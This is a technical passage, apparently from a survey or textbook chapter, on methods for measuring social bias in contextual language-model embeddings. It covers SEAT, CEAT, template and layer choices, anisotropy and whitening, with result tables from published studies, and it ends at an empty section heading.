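The scores described so far need one vector per word, which a static embedding supplies by lookup. To test "nurse" in BERT, a researcher must first choose what text to put around the word, which layer to use, what to do if the model splits the word into pieces, and whether to keep one vector or many. These choices can change a score's sign even when the word sets, model and formula stay the same.

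### Split words, reading direction and layers

Contextual models divide text into tokens, which are common words and fragments of rarer ones, and compute a vector for each token. A teaching handout from Stanford shows "kitten" split into "kit" and "##ten", where "##" marks a continuation. To get a single vector for a split word, researchers usually average the vectors of its fragments or keep only the first or last one. Because rare words are split more often, a test that compares common names with rarer ones may be comparing whole words with fragments.

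Keeping the last fragment makes sense for GPT-2 and other left-to-right models. In these models a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last fragment's vector can reflect the whole word. For the same reason, in "The nurse said she was tired", the word "she" can affect BERT's vector for "nurse" but not GPT-2's. GPT-2 gives "Amy" the same vector in "Amy is here" and "Amy is a person", so averaging over the two sentences adds no information.

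The lowest layer holds each token's vector before any other word has influenced it. Ethayarajh found that the vectors become more specific to the sentence in higher layers. An early layer is therefore closest to a static embedding and probably best suits tests designed for static embeddings. But applications built on a model mostly use later layers, so a bias in layer 2 may not be the one that affects them.

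### The word alone

The simplest method is to give the model only the word, which produces a context-0 embedding. There are no sentences to choose, and no other words to add associations. The method assumes that the model processes a word alone much as it does in a sentence. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, doubt this, because a model has probably never encountered most words in isolation. If the model ignores capitals, the name "Will" and the verb "will" also have the same context-0 embedding.

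*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2022) scored the gender associations of occupations in BERT using words alone and using the same words in short sentences. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.75. Scores from words alone are therefore probably good enough for a first look at a model, but not for deciding between two models with similar scores.

### Whole-sentence vectors

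*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adapts WEAT to sentences. Its Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) inserts each word into templates that have as little meaning of their own as possible, such as "This is ...", "... is here" and "... are things". It then computes one vector per sentence and applies the WEAT formulas to these vectors in place of word vectors.

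The way to get a sentence vector depends on the model. For GloVe, May and colleagues averaged the word vectors. For GPT, they took the vector of the last token, the only one that can reflect the whole sentence. For BERT, they took the vector of a special marker at the start of every input. Developers often train classifiers on this marker's vector, but before such training it may not summarise the sentence well. Using SEAT means assuming that it does, and that the template contributes no associations.

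The table gives effect sizes for three of the tests. Asterisks mark results significant at the 0.01 level before correction for the number of tests. In the single-word rows, the word is the entire input, but BERT's figures still come from the marker, not from context-0 embeddings of the words themselves.

| Test | Input | GloVe | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flowers / insects, pleasantness | Word | 1.50* | 0.20 | 0.22 |
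| | Sentences | 1.56* | 0.81* | 0.62* |
| European / African American names, pleasantness | Word | 1.41* | 0.60* | −0.11 |
| | Sentences | 0.52* | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Male / female names, career and family | Word | 1.81* | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| | Sentences | 1.74* | 0.35 | 0.08 |

May and colleagues concluded that SEAT can detect the presence of bias but not its absence. BERT scored very low on the career stereotype that was so strong in GloVe, but its word-level score for flowers and insects was just as low. BERT is unlikely to have learned so little about which of the two people find pleasant, so the method was probably missing associations that the model had.

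May and colleagues had further reason for caution because two nearly identical tests gave conflicting results for BERT and GPT. Both tests measure association with male and female words, one comparing mathematics with the arts and the other comparing science with the arts. On the sentence versions, GloVe gave a p-value of 0.00001 for both. BERT gave 0.00001 for mathematics and 0.14 for science, while GPT gave 0.89 for mathematics and 0.0001 for science. Such large disagreements would be surprising if the sentence vectors captured a general association between men and scientific subjects. May and colleagues suggest that the templates may carry more meaning than intended, or that cosine similarity may be a poor measure for these models.

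A third piece of their evidence was that the model ELMo produced p-values for three related tests of racial bias in the opposite order from what the sizes of the word sets would suggest. They took this as a sign that ELMo's vectors for similar words had little in common. Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, later traced the odd ELMo results to a coding error that retrieved vectors for characters instead of tokens. Fixing the error changed ELMo's sentence score on the career test from −0.38 to 1.38.

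The p-values for every model are also flawed, because the permutation test shuffles near-copies such as "This is Amy" and "Amy is here" as if they were separate pieces of evidence. Inserting eight names into several templates gives the test several times as many vectors, which probably explains why the sentence tests produced more significant results than the word tests even though their effect sizes tended to be smaller. Shuffling whole names, with all the sentences about each name kept together, would give more accurate p-values.

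Sentence vectors can represent situations as well as words. Psychologists have found that people tend to dislike women who clearly succeed in a stereotypically male job, and to doubt women's competence when their success is less clear. May and colleagues tested for these biases by inserting male and female names into "... is an engineer with superior technical skills" and comparing the results with sentences such as "The engineer is likable". After they corrected for the number of tests, the only significant results came from control versions of the competence test that used neutral templates. So they found some association between women and incompetence, but no reliable evidence that it depended on the situation.

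### The word's own vector in a template

Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, kept the templates but used the vector of the inserted word instead of the sentence vector. Their reasoning was that a sentence vector mixes the word with its surroundings, which can hide a bias. These are their effect sizes for the career test:

| Model | Word alone | Whole sentence | Word's own vector in the sentence |
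|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT, 12 layers | −0.49 | −0.74 | 0.67 |
| BERT, 24 layers | −0.51 | −0.57 | −0.04 |
| GPT | −0.10 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | −0.25 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| GPT-2, 345 million parameters | −0.27 | 0.25 | −0.26 |

Switching from sentence vectors to word vectors changed the smaller BERT's result from a reversed stereotype to the expected one. The larger GPT-2's result changed in the opposite direction, so sentence vectors don't always hide the stereotype. Across all 92 tests, which covered gender, race, disability, age and combinations of race and gender, 48% of the smaller BERT's results were significant in the stereotypical direction, compared with 33% for the larger BERT. GloVe's share was 58%, but of only 60 tests, because a static embedding gives a word the same vector in every sentence.

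Tan and Celis recommend using both kinds of vector because each picked up biases that the other missed. This is reasonable for finding possible problems, but a researcher who runs two tests and reports whichever is significant will get more false positives. If the results have opposite signs, it isn't clear what she should report.

Delobelle and colleagues provide better evidence for preferring the word's own vector. They drew 20 random subsets of occupations and scored each one in BERT with eleven templates. If neutral templates add nothing, a subset that scores high with one should also score high with the others. With the opening marker's vector, the correlations between templates were often weak and sometimes negative, reaching −0.48 between "The ... is a person" and "It is the ...". With the word's own vector, the scores from "This is the ..." correlated at 0.63 to 0.97 with those from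 the other seven SEAT templates. Chance must account for some of the disagreement, since subsets of one list differ only moderately, but it can't be the main reason, since the same subsets gave consistent results with the word's own vector.

They also tested the templates' neutrality more directly by measuring how much each one changes the probabilities that BERT assigns to gendered words in the gap. They used relative entropy, which is 0 when two templates give identical probabilities. Compared with "This is the ...", "That is the ..." scored 0.05 and "The ... is an engineer" scored 1.49. One supposedly neutral template, "The ... is a" followed by a blank for the model to fill in, scored 0.83. That is higher than the 0.72 for "The ... is a nurse with superior technical skills", which the researchers had included as an example of a template that is not neutral.

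The handling of split words mattered less, since scores from the first fragment and from the average of all fragments correlated at 0.90. Another variant gives the model the word alone and averages the word's vectors over the first four layers. Its scores correlated at 0.72 to 0.79 with those from the other methods that use the word's own vector. Scores from the marker's vector in a template correlated with those from these methods at only 0.45 to 0.59.

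### Averages over real sentences

Templates are also unusual text. Bommasani and colleagues object that models learn from meaningful sentences, and that "This is ..." depends on pointing at something and doesn't suit every kind of word, verbs in particular. They instead built a vector for each word from sentences that people had written:

1. Collect sentences that contain the word.
2. Run each sentence through the model and average the vectors of the word's fragments.
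3. Average the results over all the sentences, separately for each layer.

This averaging turns a contextual model into a static embedding, to which a researcher can apply WEAT or a concept direction without changes. To check the embedding's quality, Bommasani and colleagues compared cosine similarities with people's ratings of how similar or related two words are, using 4,917 word pairs. The averages matched people's ratings much better than vectors the model produced for words without a sentence. Using a million sentences, or roughly 500 for each of about 2,000 words, the best layer of the 24-layer BERT reached a rank correlation of 0.52 on one standard set of ratings, compared with 0.44 for Word2vec and 0.37 for GloVe. Choosing the best layer separately for each set of ratings gives BERT an advantage, but it still scored higher than both on every set with a single fixed layer.

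The best layer was in the first quarter of the model when there were few sentences, and higher up when there were more. For ratings of verbs, the best layer of the 12-layer BERT rose from layer 1 with 10,000 sentences in total to layer 4 with 500,000. This is probably because a word's vectors vary more between sentences in the upper layers, so a stable average requires more sentences. A researcher should therefore choose the layer and the number of sentences together, and someone with only five sentences per word has good reason to use a layer near the bottom of the model.

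Agreement about similarity doesn't show which layer to use for measuring stereotypes. Bommasani and colleagues computed 3,542 bias scores across models, layers, groups, word lists and scoring rules, and found that where the bias appeared depended on the scoring rule. In the 12-layer BERT, one gender score rose until the second-to-last layer, another was high in the first and last layers and lower in the middle, and a third stayed roughly flat. The scores differ partly because the first one averages cosines without subtracting one gender from the other, so it rises whenever all the vectors become more alike. The 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT also showed different patterns, although they were trained on the same text. One layer's score is therefore weak evidence about the training text, or even about the rest of the model.

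Averaging a word's vectors across sentences assumes that the sentences represent the word's normal use and that the mean is a sensible summary. If a third of the sentences with "Will" use it as a verb, the average will lie somewhere between the name and the verb. The researcher can remove those sentences before averaging, unlike with GloVe.

A more serious problem is that real sentences contain associations of their own. If most of the collected sentences about nurses contain "she", the vectors for "nurse" will reflect that, and the score will partly measure the collected sentences instead of the model. One check is to swap names between sentences, so that "Amy" and "John" appear in the same contexts. Any remaining difference must then come from how the model processes the names.

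### A distribution over real sentences

An average hides how much an association varies from one sentence to another. Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, kept this variation in their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT). They collected sentences containing the WEAT words from 500 million comments posted on Reddit in 2014. For BERT, GPT and GPT-2 they used the top layer and the last fragment of each word, and for ELMo they added up the layers. The test then works as follows:

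1. Choose one sentence at random for every word in the four sets, and take the word's vector in that sentence.
2. Compute the WEAT effect size $d_i$ from these vectors.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times with new sentences, reusing sentences only for words that occur in fewer than 10,000 of them.
4. Combine the 10,000 effect sizes into a weighted average.

There are too many combinations to try them all. Even with five words in each set and two sentences for each word, there are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, combinations.

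The weights come from meta-analysis, the statistical method for combining separate studies of one question. A random-effects model assumes that the true effect differs between studies, as it might between contexts here. If $V_i$ is the variance within sample $i$ and $N$ is the number of samples, the calculation starts with

$$W_i = \frac{1}{V_i}, \qquad Q = \sum W_i d_i^2 - \frac{\left(\sum W_i d_i\right)^2}{\sum W_i}, \qquad c = \sum W_i - \frac{\sum W_i^2}{\sum W_i}$$

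$Q$ measures how much the effect sizes differ from each other. If they differed only because of the variance within samples, $Q$ would be around $N-1$, so the method attributes any excess to real differences between contexts:

$$\sigma^2 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{Q-(N-1)}{c}\right)$$

The combined effect size and its standard error are then

$$d = \frac{\sum v_i d_i}{\sum v_i}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum v_i}}, \qquad \text{where } v_i = \frac{1}{V_i + \sigma^2}$$

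A two-sided p-value follows from comparing $d/\text{SE}$ with a normal distribution.

The weighting probably changes the result little. Guo and Caliskan set $V_i$ to the variance of the words' association scores, whereas an ordinary meta-analysis would use the uncertainty of the effect size itself. The scores are differences between cosines, so their variance is usually small. If $\sigma^2$ is much larger than $V_i$, the weights are almost equal and the result is close to a plain average.

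These are the combined effect sizes for a selection of the tests:

| Target sets | Attribute sets | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.40 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| Instruments / weapons | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.56 | 0.94 | 1.12 | −0.27 |
| European / African American names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
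| Male / female names | Career / family | 1.27 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Mathematics / arts | Male / female | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Science / arts | Male / female | 0.33 | −0.07 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Names of African American women / European American men | Stereotypes of each group | 1.24 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Names of Mexican American women / European American men | Stereotypes of each group | 1.31 | 0.68 | −0.06 | 0.38 |

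Every result in the table is significant, even the −0.01 for mathematics in GPT-2, and most have p-values below $10^{-30}$. This is because the standard error shrinks as the researcher draws more samples. Suppose that the effect sizes have a standard deviation of 0.5 between samples. With 10,000 samples, the standard error is about 0.005, so a combined effect of 0.02 is four standard errors from zero and has a p-value of about 0.00006. With 1,000 samples, the same effect has a p-value of about 0.2. Guo and Caliskan found that five results lost their significance when they used 1,000 samples, although no effect size changed by as much as 0.1. As with WEAT, the p-value also doesn't show whether the result would hold for other words, so the effect sizes are the useful part.

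The choice of sentences also affected the results. Guo and Caliskan repeated the tests with the same collection of sentences for all four models and regarded the differences from their first results as small. For BERT, however, the career effect fell from 0.92 to 0.41 and the flower effect from 0.97 to 0.64. Using the same sentences allows a fairer comparison between models, and with them BERT's career effect was much closer to GPT-2's (0.34) than to ELMo's (1.31).

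They conclude that ELMo was the most biased of the four models and GPT-2 the least, and that bias falls as a model's vectors depend more on context. But the method probably failed to detect what GPT-2 had learned, as with BERT in the SEAT results. In the control tests, GPT-2 associated flowers with pleasantness only slightly more than it did insects, and it apparently associated weapons with pleasantness more than it did musical instruments.

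Part of the failure may come from the effect size formula. CEAT takes each word's vector from a single random sentence, and the differences between sentences spread out the words' associations, which increases the denominator of $d$. For example, suppose male and female names differ by 0.10 in their average association, and names within each group have a standard deviation of 0.03. Then $d$ is 1.71. If the random choice of sentences adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.10, $d$ falls to about 0.86, although the average gap between male and female names is still 0.10. A model whose vectors depend more on context would therefore look less biased even if the stereotype were equally strong. For the same reason, a CEAT score is not directly comparable to a WEAT score on averaged vectors.

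Guo and Caliskan also report that the effects were strongest for groups defined by both race and gender. The attribute words in those tests came from a study in which people listed stereotypes of each group, such as "maids" and "feisty" for Mexican American women. The racial tests used general words for pleasant and unpleasant things. Words chosen for a particular group will fit it better than general words, so the larger effects don't necessarily mean the models are more biased against these women than against African Americans in general.

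### Comparing the methods

Husse and Spitz ran sentence-vector SEAT, the version with the word's own vector, and CEAT on the same five models and eight tests. They added OPT and BLOOM, two left-to-right models released in 2022. Their effect sizes for the career test were:

| Model | Sentence vector | Word's own vector in a template | CEAT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ELMo | 1.38 | 1.41 | 1.43 |
| BERT | 1.05 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
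| GPT-2 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| OPT | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| BLOOM | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

Without the ELMo error, the methods agree better than the earlier literature suggested. All three rank ELMo first and put GPT-2 and BLOOM near zero. But the sentence vectors and CEAT give opposite answers on whether OPT has a strong career stereotype. Across the eight tests, the two template methods had a correlation of 0.84 in ELMo but −0.44 in BERT, where tests that scored high with one method tended to score low with the other.

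Husse and Spitz repeated the earlier work with mixed results. On the career test, BERT's score for sentence vectors went from −0.34 to 1.05, though they describe their BERT scores as only slightly different from the originals and attribute the differences to cleaned-up templates and a different version of the model. They call CEAT robust, and most of its scores stayed close to the originals, but GPT-2's career effect fell from 0.34 to 0.03 with a new sample of Reddit comments.

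Overall, sentence vectors gave smaller effects and fewer significant results than word vectors, although BERT's career test was an exception. Husse and Spitz recommend word vectors, which are also closer to what WEAT was designed for. Using the first fragment of a split word, the last one or the average made no apparent difference. Their comparison of templates with Reddit comments was inconclusive, with templates giving larger effects on average and Reddit comments giving a larger number of significant ones. The larger effects are not evidence that templates measure bias better, because varied sentences could shrink effects by adding noise to the denominator of $d$. When Husse and Spitz included OPT and BLOOM, they no longer saw a link between how much a model's vectors depend on context and how biased it appears.

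They also tried a method that compares the probabilities BERT assigns to words in a gap, instead of using vectors. The probabilities of rare words were too small for the program to handle, and the results changed considerably when they simplified the word lists. Avoiding embeddings therefore doesn't by itself make a test more stable.

### When the context contradicts the stereotype

All the methods that use sentences rely on context to affect a word's vector, but the effect can be surprisingly weak. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, tested whether an occupation's vector changes when the sentence gives the person's gender, as in the Dutch for "She is a plumber". They trained a BERT model from scratch on 508 Dutch books, about 26 million words. They then trained a linear classifier to separate male from female words, using the vectors of gendered words such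 as "king" and "queen" in sentences from the books. It was right more than 92% of the time on words it had not been trained on. They used the classifier's gender direction to score occupations in 5,148 template sentences, taking vectors from the final layer and averaging the vectors of the pieces when a word was split.

The occupation's vector fell on the correct side of the gender direction in 82.5% of sentences when the person's gender matched the majority in the occupation, and in 43.7% when it didn't. For women in mostly male occupations, the figure was only 9% with the ordinary job title. Many Dutch occupations also have a female form, such as *directrice* for a female director, and with these forms the figure was 83%. The ending of the word therefore had much more influence than the subject of the sentence.

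These percentages depend on where zero lies on the gender direction, which is often unreliable. Klein and colleagues used the sign of the projection and left out the constant that the classifier adds before deciding, so the whole scale may be shifted towards one gender. Comparing male and female subjects avoids most of this problem. For mostly male occupations with ordinary titles, the vector fell on the male side in 93% of sentences about men and 91% of sentences about women. For mostly female occupations, it fell on the male side in 40% of sentences about either gender. Changing the subject from a man to a woman therefore barely affected which side the occupation fell on, though it may have produced smaller shifts that didn't cross zero.

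The vector for "she" may still contain the information that the plumber is a woman, and later processing could use it. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the model on any practical task. The model was also tiny by current standards. The original BERT learned from about 3.3 billion words, more than a hundred times as many as this model did, and may combine a subject with an occupation more effectively.

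The result also suggests another reading of the template comparison by Delobelle and colleagues. A word's own vector may give consistent scores across templates partly because short templates hardly affect it. This insensitivity is useful for measuring the association that a word carries by default, but it means that inserting "she" into a template is not enough to measure how a model represents a female plumber. A researcher who wants to measure that should first check that the same occupation scores differently after "he" than after "she".

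## How crowded vector spaces distort similarity scores

In the CEAT results, GPT-2's vectors linked weapons with pleasantness slightly more than they linked musical instruments with it. One possible reason is that nearly all of GPT-2's vectors point in much the same direction, which researchers call anisotropy. They usually measure it by the average cosine between randomly chosen words, which would be about 0 if the vectors were spread evenly in all directions. Ethayarajh found averages of roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2 and almost 1 in its last layer, where a cosine of 0.95 can therefore mean that two words are unusually different. The vectors of BERT and ELMo were also generally more crowded in the upper layers.

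### What a shared component does to the cosines

A small example shows when crowding matters for a concept test. Suppose "career" is again at (1, 0), "family" at (0, 1), "John" at (0.8, 0.6) and "Amy" at (0.6, 0.8), so each vector has length 1. We then add a third number, unrelated to careers or families, to each vector.

| Third number | Name | Cosine with "career" | Cosine with "family" | Association |
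|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | John | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| | Amy | 0.600 | 0.800 | −0.200 |
| 10 for every word | John | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.002 |
| | Amy | 0.996 | 0.998 | −0.002 |
| 4 for "Amy" and "career", 1 for "John" and "family" | John | 0.823 | 0.800 | 0.023 |
| | Amy | 0.976 | 0.823 | 0.153 |

When the shared component is 10 for every word, all the cosines are close to 1 and the difference between the names almost disappears. But every association shrinks by the same factor, 101, so WEAT's d and p-value don't change. Crowding alone therefore doesn't distort WEAT's results, at least when all words share the same component and are otherwise of equal length.

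The distortion is most serious in the last two rows, where the third number varies between words. "Amy" is now more strongly associated with "career" than "John" is, although the first two numbers haven't changed. Subtracting the average third number, 2.5, from every word's third number makes this worse. The remaining values, 1.5 and −1.5, give "John" an association of −1.32 and "Amy" one of 1.32. The average cosine can therefore be a poor guide to how badly a test is distorted, because it mostly reflects what the words share.

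### A few dominant dimensions

Static embeddings have a mild form of the problem. Mu and Viswanath (2017) found in *All-but-the-Top* that the average of all the GloVe vectors has a length of 3.15, while individual vectors have an average length of 8.30. This shared average alone would give two unrelated words a cosine similarity of roughly 0.14. Even after subtracting this average, the vectors varied far more along about 10 directions than along the rest of the 300 dimensions.

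The two strongest of these directions are closely related to how often a word occurs. This fits the experiments with shuffled text, in which a word's frequency alone changed its gender score. Mu and Viswanath subtracted the average vector, then removed the two strongest directions from GloVe and the three strongest from word2vec. After this, cosines agreed better with people's ratings of word similarity in 13 of 14 comparisons. *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) explains that frequency arguably has little to do with meaning, so removing its influence should leave a better measure of meaning.

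In contextual models, a single dimension (one position in a vector's list of numbers) can dominate cosine similarity. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) calculated how much each dimension $i$ contributes to the cosine of two vectors $u$ and $v$, which is $u_i v_i / (\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert)$. One of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2's last layer produced 76% of the average cosine between random words. In layer 11 of another model, XLNet, one dimension produced more than 99%.

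They then checked whether these dimensions only raised all the cosines, as in the middle rows of the example, or also determined which words looked similar. They removed the top dimensions and compared the new cosines with the old ones. When they removed one dimension from layer 11 of BERT, the new cosines accounted for only 5% of the variance in the old ones. When they removed three from GPT-2's last layer, the figure was 23%. For word2vec, it was above 99% even when they removed three.

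These dimensions affect the models' word predictions much less than they affect the cosines. When Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero, the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed, although the gap between the two effects was smaller in BERT. The dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens in first position had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. When a researcher gives GPT-2 a word without a sentence, that word is always in first position, which is another reason to distrust GPT-2's context-0 embeddings.

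### Ways to correct for crowding

The simplest correction is to subtract the average cosine of random pairs from each measured cosine, as Ethayarajh did. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) does this for each model and layer, because random questions had average cosines above 0.90 in several of the Qwen models. The correction makes sense for comparing raw cosines between models, but it doesn't change WEAT scores, because WEAT already subtracts one average cosine from another and the baseline cancels.

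Other corrections change the vectors themselves. Timkey and van Schijndel compared four of them, using people's similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs:

- Subtracting the average vector helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions also vary a great deal.
- Subtracting the average and deleting the strongest directions generally helped, but the result depended heavily on how many directions they deleted.
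- Standardising, which subtracts each dimension's average and divides by its standard deviation, gave the most consistent improvement.
- Replacing each number with its rank within the vector helped in every layer, though often less than standardising.

After standardisation, similarity scores from the later layers matched human judgements about as well as those from the middle layers. A few dominant dimensions may therefore partly explain the poor agreement that Bommasani and colleagues found in later layers, and those layers may be more usable for concept tests than they seemed.

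### Whitening step by step

Whitening goes further than standardising because it also removes correlations between dimensions. For a concept test, the procedure is:

1. Collect a large reference sample of the model's vectors, $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and compute their average $\mu$.
2. Compute the covariance matrix, which records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together:

$$C = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \mu)(x_i - \mu)^\top$$

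3. Decompose it as $C = U \Lambda U^\top$. The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary without correlation, and the diagonal of $\Lambda$ holds the variance along each.
4. Subtract $\mu$ from the vector of each test word and divide its extent along each direction by the square root of the variance there:

$$z = U \Lambda^{-1/2} U^\top (x - \mu)$$

5. Run the test on the new vectors $z$.

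If the vectors have a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along another, the procedure divides their components along the first direction by 10 and leaves those along the second unchanged. The vectors in the reference sample then vary equally in all directions.

The reference sample needs to be much larger than the number of dimensions. Whitening the 32 words of the career test in a 768-dimensional space, with only those words as the reference sample, would give every pair the same cosine and remove all associations.

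### Whitening applied to WEAT

In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) ran the ten original WEAT tests on seven models before and after whitening. They took up to 100,000 reference samples per model from Wikipedia articles. For the contextual models, they averaged each word's final-layer vectors over up to 20 sentences. Two of the models are SimCSE versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which have extra training that pushes the vectors of different sentences apart.

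Ono and colleagues used a version of whitening called ZCA because it changes the vectors as little as possible on average. This choice doesn't affect WEAT scores, because all versions of whitening that use the same covariance matrix give the same vectors up to a rotation or reflection, which leaves every cosine unchanged.

The table gives the average cosine before whitening, the rank correlation with people's ratings of word pairs (WordSim-353) and sentence pairs (STS-B), and the number of WEAT tests that gained or lost significance.

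| Model | Average cosine before | Word similarity | Sentence similarity | Tests that changed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.26 → 0.62 | 0.43 → 0.60 | 5 of 10 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.45 → 0.56 | 0.65 → 0.65 | 1 of 10 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.56 → 0.66 | 0.63 → 0.58 | 5 of 10 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.475 | 0.54 → 0.53 | 0.85 → 0.81 | 3 of 10 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 | 0.72 → 0.73 | 0.84 → 0.79 | 4 of 10 |
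| GloVe | 0.192 | 0.48 → 0.59 | 0.56 → 0.60 | 1 of 10 |
| word2vec | 0.059 | 0.69 → 0.66 | 0.71 → 0.68 | 3 of 10 |

After whitening, the average cosine was 0.04 in GloVe, 0.013 in word2vec and at most 0.002 in the others. Averages near zero were almost inevitable because whitening subtracts the average vector and evens out the variance. They aren't evidence that the test scores became more accurate.

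Of the 70 WEAT results, 32 were significant both times, 16 were significant neither time, 12 lost significance and 10 gained it. The total number of significant results therefore fell only from 44 to 42, but 10 of those 42 had not been significant before.

Counting by significance also misses some large changes in effect size and includes some small ones. On the test with 32 European American and 32 African American names, GPT-2's effect fell from 1.24 to 0.57 and counts as unchanged, while SimCSE-BERT's fell from 0.50 to 0.32 and counts as lost. When Ono and colleagues also counted effects that moved by more than 0.5, 29 of 70 results had changed.

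Some effects reversed direction. On the test of mathematics, the arts and gender, GPT-2's score went from −0.58, the opposite of the stereotype, to 0.69, which matches the stereotype. Ono and colleagues suggest that severe crowding can invert the apparent direction of an association, and the small example shows how this could happen. But neither score was significant (p = 0.86 and p = 0.09), so this reversal is weak evidence.

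#### The control tests

The best evidence for whitening comes from the two tests with an uncontroversial answer, flowers against insects and musical instruments against weapons. The models gave the expected significant result in 10 of 14 cases before whitening and in 13 afterwards. GPT-2's effect rose from 0.25 to 1.13 for flowers and from −0.87 to 1.05 for instruments. GPT-2 had evidently learned the usual associations, but the raw cosines did not reflect them.

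The exception is SimCSE-RoBERTa, whose effect for instruments and weapons dropped from 1.47 to 0.15 after whitening. Whitening most likely damaged a working measurement here, because it's hard to believe that the original result was an artefact and that the model doesn't distinguish violins from guns.

#### The race tests

Eight of the 12 lost results, including all three of BERT's, came from the three tests that compare European American and African American names. On two tests with 16 names per group, GPT-2's effect fell from 0.94 to −0.33 and from 0.91 to −0.27. Ono and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism but suggest it depends on how the names lie relative to the directions of greatest variance.

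Word frequency is one possible explanation. The African American names are probably rarer in the training text, and Mu and Viswanath found that the strongest directions in static embeddings encode word frequency. If part of the racial effect was a difference between common and rare names, whitening would correctly shrink it. But the strongest directions may also contain real associations with race, and whitening would shrink those too. The scores would look the same in both cases, so matching the names for frequency and rerunning the tests would help tell the two explanations apart.

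The eight losses are also not fully independent, because the two smaller tests use the same names. In both GloVe and word2vec, these two tests gave effects identical to two decimal places, both before and after whitening (in GloVe, 1.32 before and 0.81 after). The tests should use different attribute lists, and their effects differed in the original study, so the static models were probably given the same word lists twice by mistake. RoBERTa showed no such losses, and SimCSE-RoBERTa's racial effects grew.

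### Whether whitening removes real signal

Whitening gives every direction in the embedding space equal variance, whether or not that direction carries useful information. If embeddings vary a lot by gender because people write about men and women differently, whitening will reduce that variation along with the irrelevant kind. It also enlarges the weakest directions, which may be mostly noise.

Word2vec's vectors were hardly crowded before whitening, yet three of its results disappeared afterward, including the one for mathematics and the arts, which fell from 0.97 to 0.09, so whitening must have done something besides relieving crowding. RoBERTa's vectors were very crowded, with an average cosine of 0.954, but only one of its results changed. That fits the example, in which a large component shared by all words raises the cosines without affecting d, though nobody has checked whether this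 happened in RoBERTa.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) reports that whitening improved average agreement with human judgments of sentence similarity. In *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024) tested eight models and found that whitening helped BERT and LLaMA on sentence similarity but made OpenAI's embeddings worse. They suspect that it works only for models without further training on sentence meaning. The drops for both SimCSE models in the table above are consistent with this. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) argues that the best degree of evenness depends on the task.

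When Forooghi and colleagues trained classifiers on the vectors, whitening lowered average accuracy for all eight models. BERT lost 3 percentage points and LLaMA lost 15. These losses probably aren't direct proof that whitening destroys information, because whitening is reversible if the reference sample is large enough. A classifier could then, in principle, recover all the original information.

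LLaMA's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, and some of the datasets had fewer sentences than that. If Forooghi and colleagues computed the whitening separately for each dataset, as their description suggests, the smaller datasets had too few sentences to compute it reliably. This would help explain why LLaMA lost about 30 points on two datasets with fewer than 6,000 sentences but only 10 to 12 on the four with more than 8,000. Even those smaller losses are substantial, which suggests that whitening can make real distinctions harder to find.

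Ono and colleagues had a far larger sample relative to their 768 dimensions. But they took the reference statistics for the contextual models from sentences, while the test words had vectors averaged over several sentences. The two kinds of vector may have different averages and spreads. If so, whitening would even out the test words less well than the near-zero cosines imply. They didn't test other reference texts, or other values of the small constant (0.001) that they added to each variance to keep the weakest directions from being scaled up too much. They also didn't compare whitening with standardising, which changes the vectors less and which Timkey and van Schijndel had found effective.

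They recommend publishing the whitened scores alongside the raw ones. This is sensible, and a researcher can also run the flower and instrument tests first as a check. If whitening restores the expected results in a model, there is some reason to prefer the whitened scores for that model's other tests. Whitening removes the expected results in SimCSE-RoBERTa, so the check gives no reason to prefer the whitened scores there.

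### Larger and newer models

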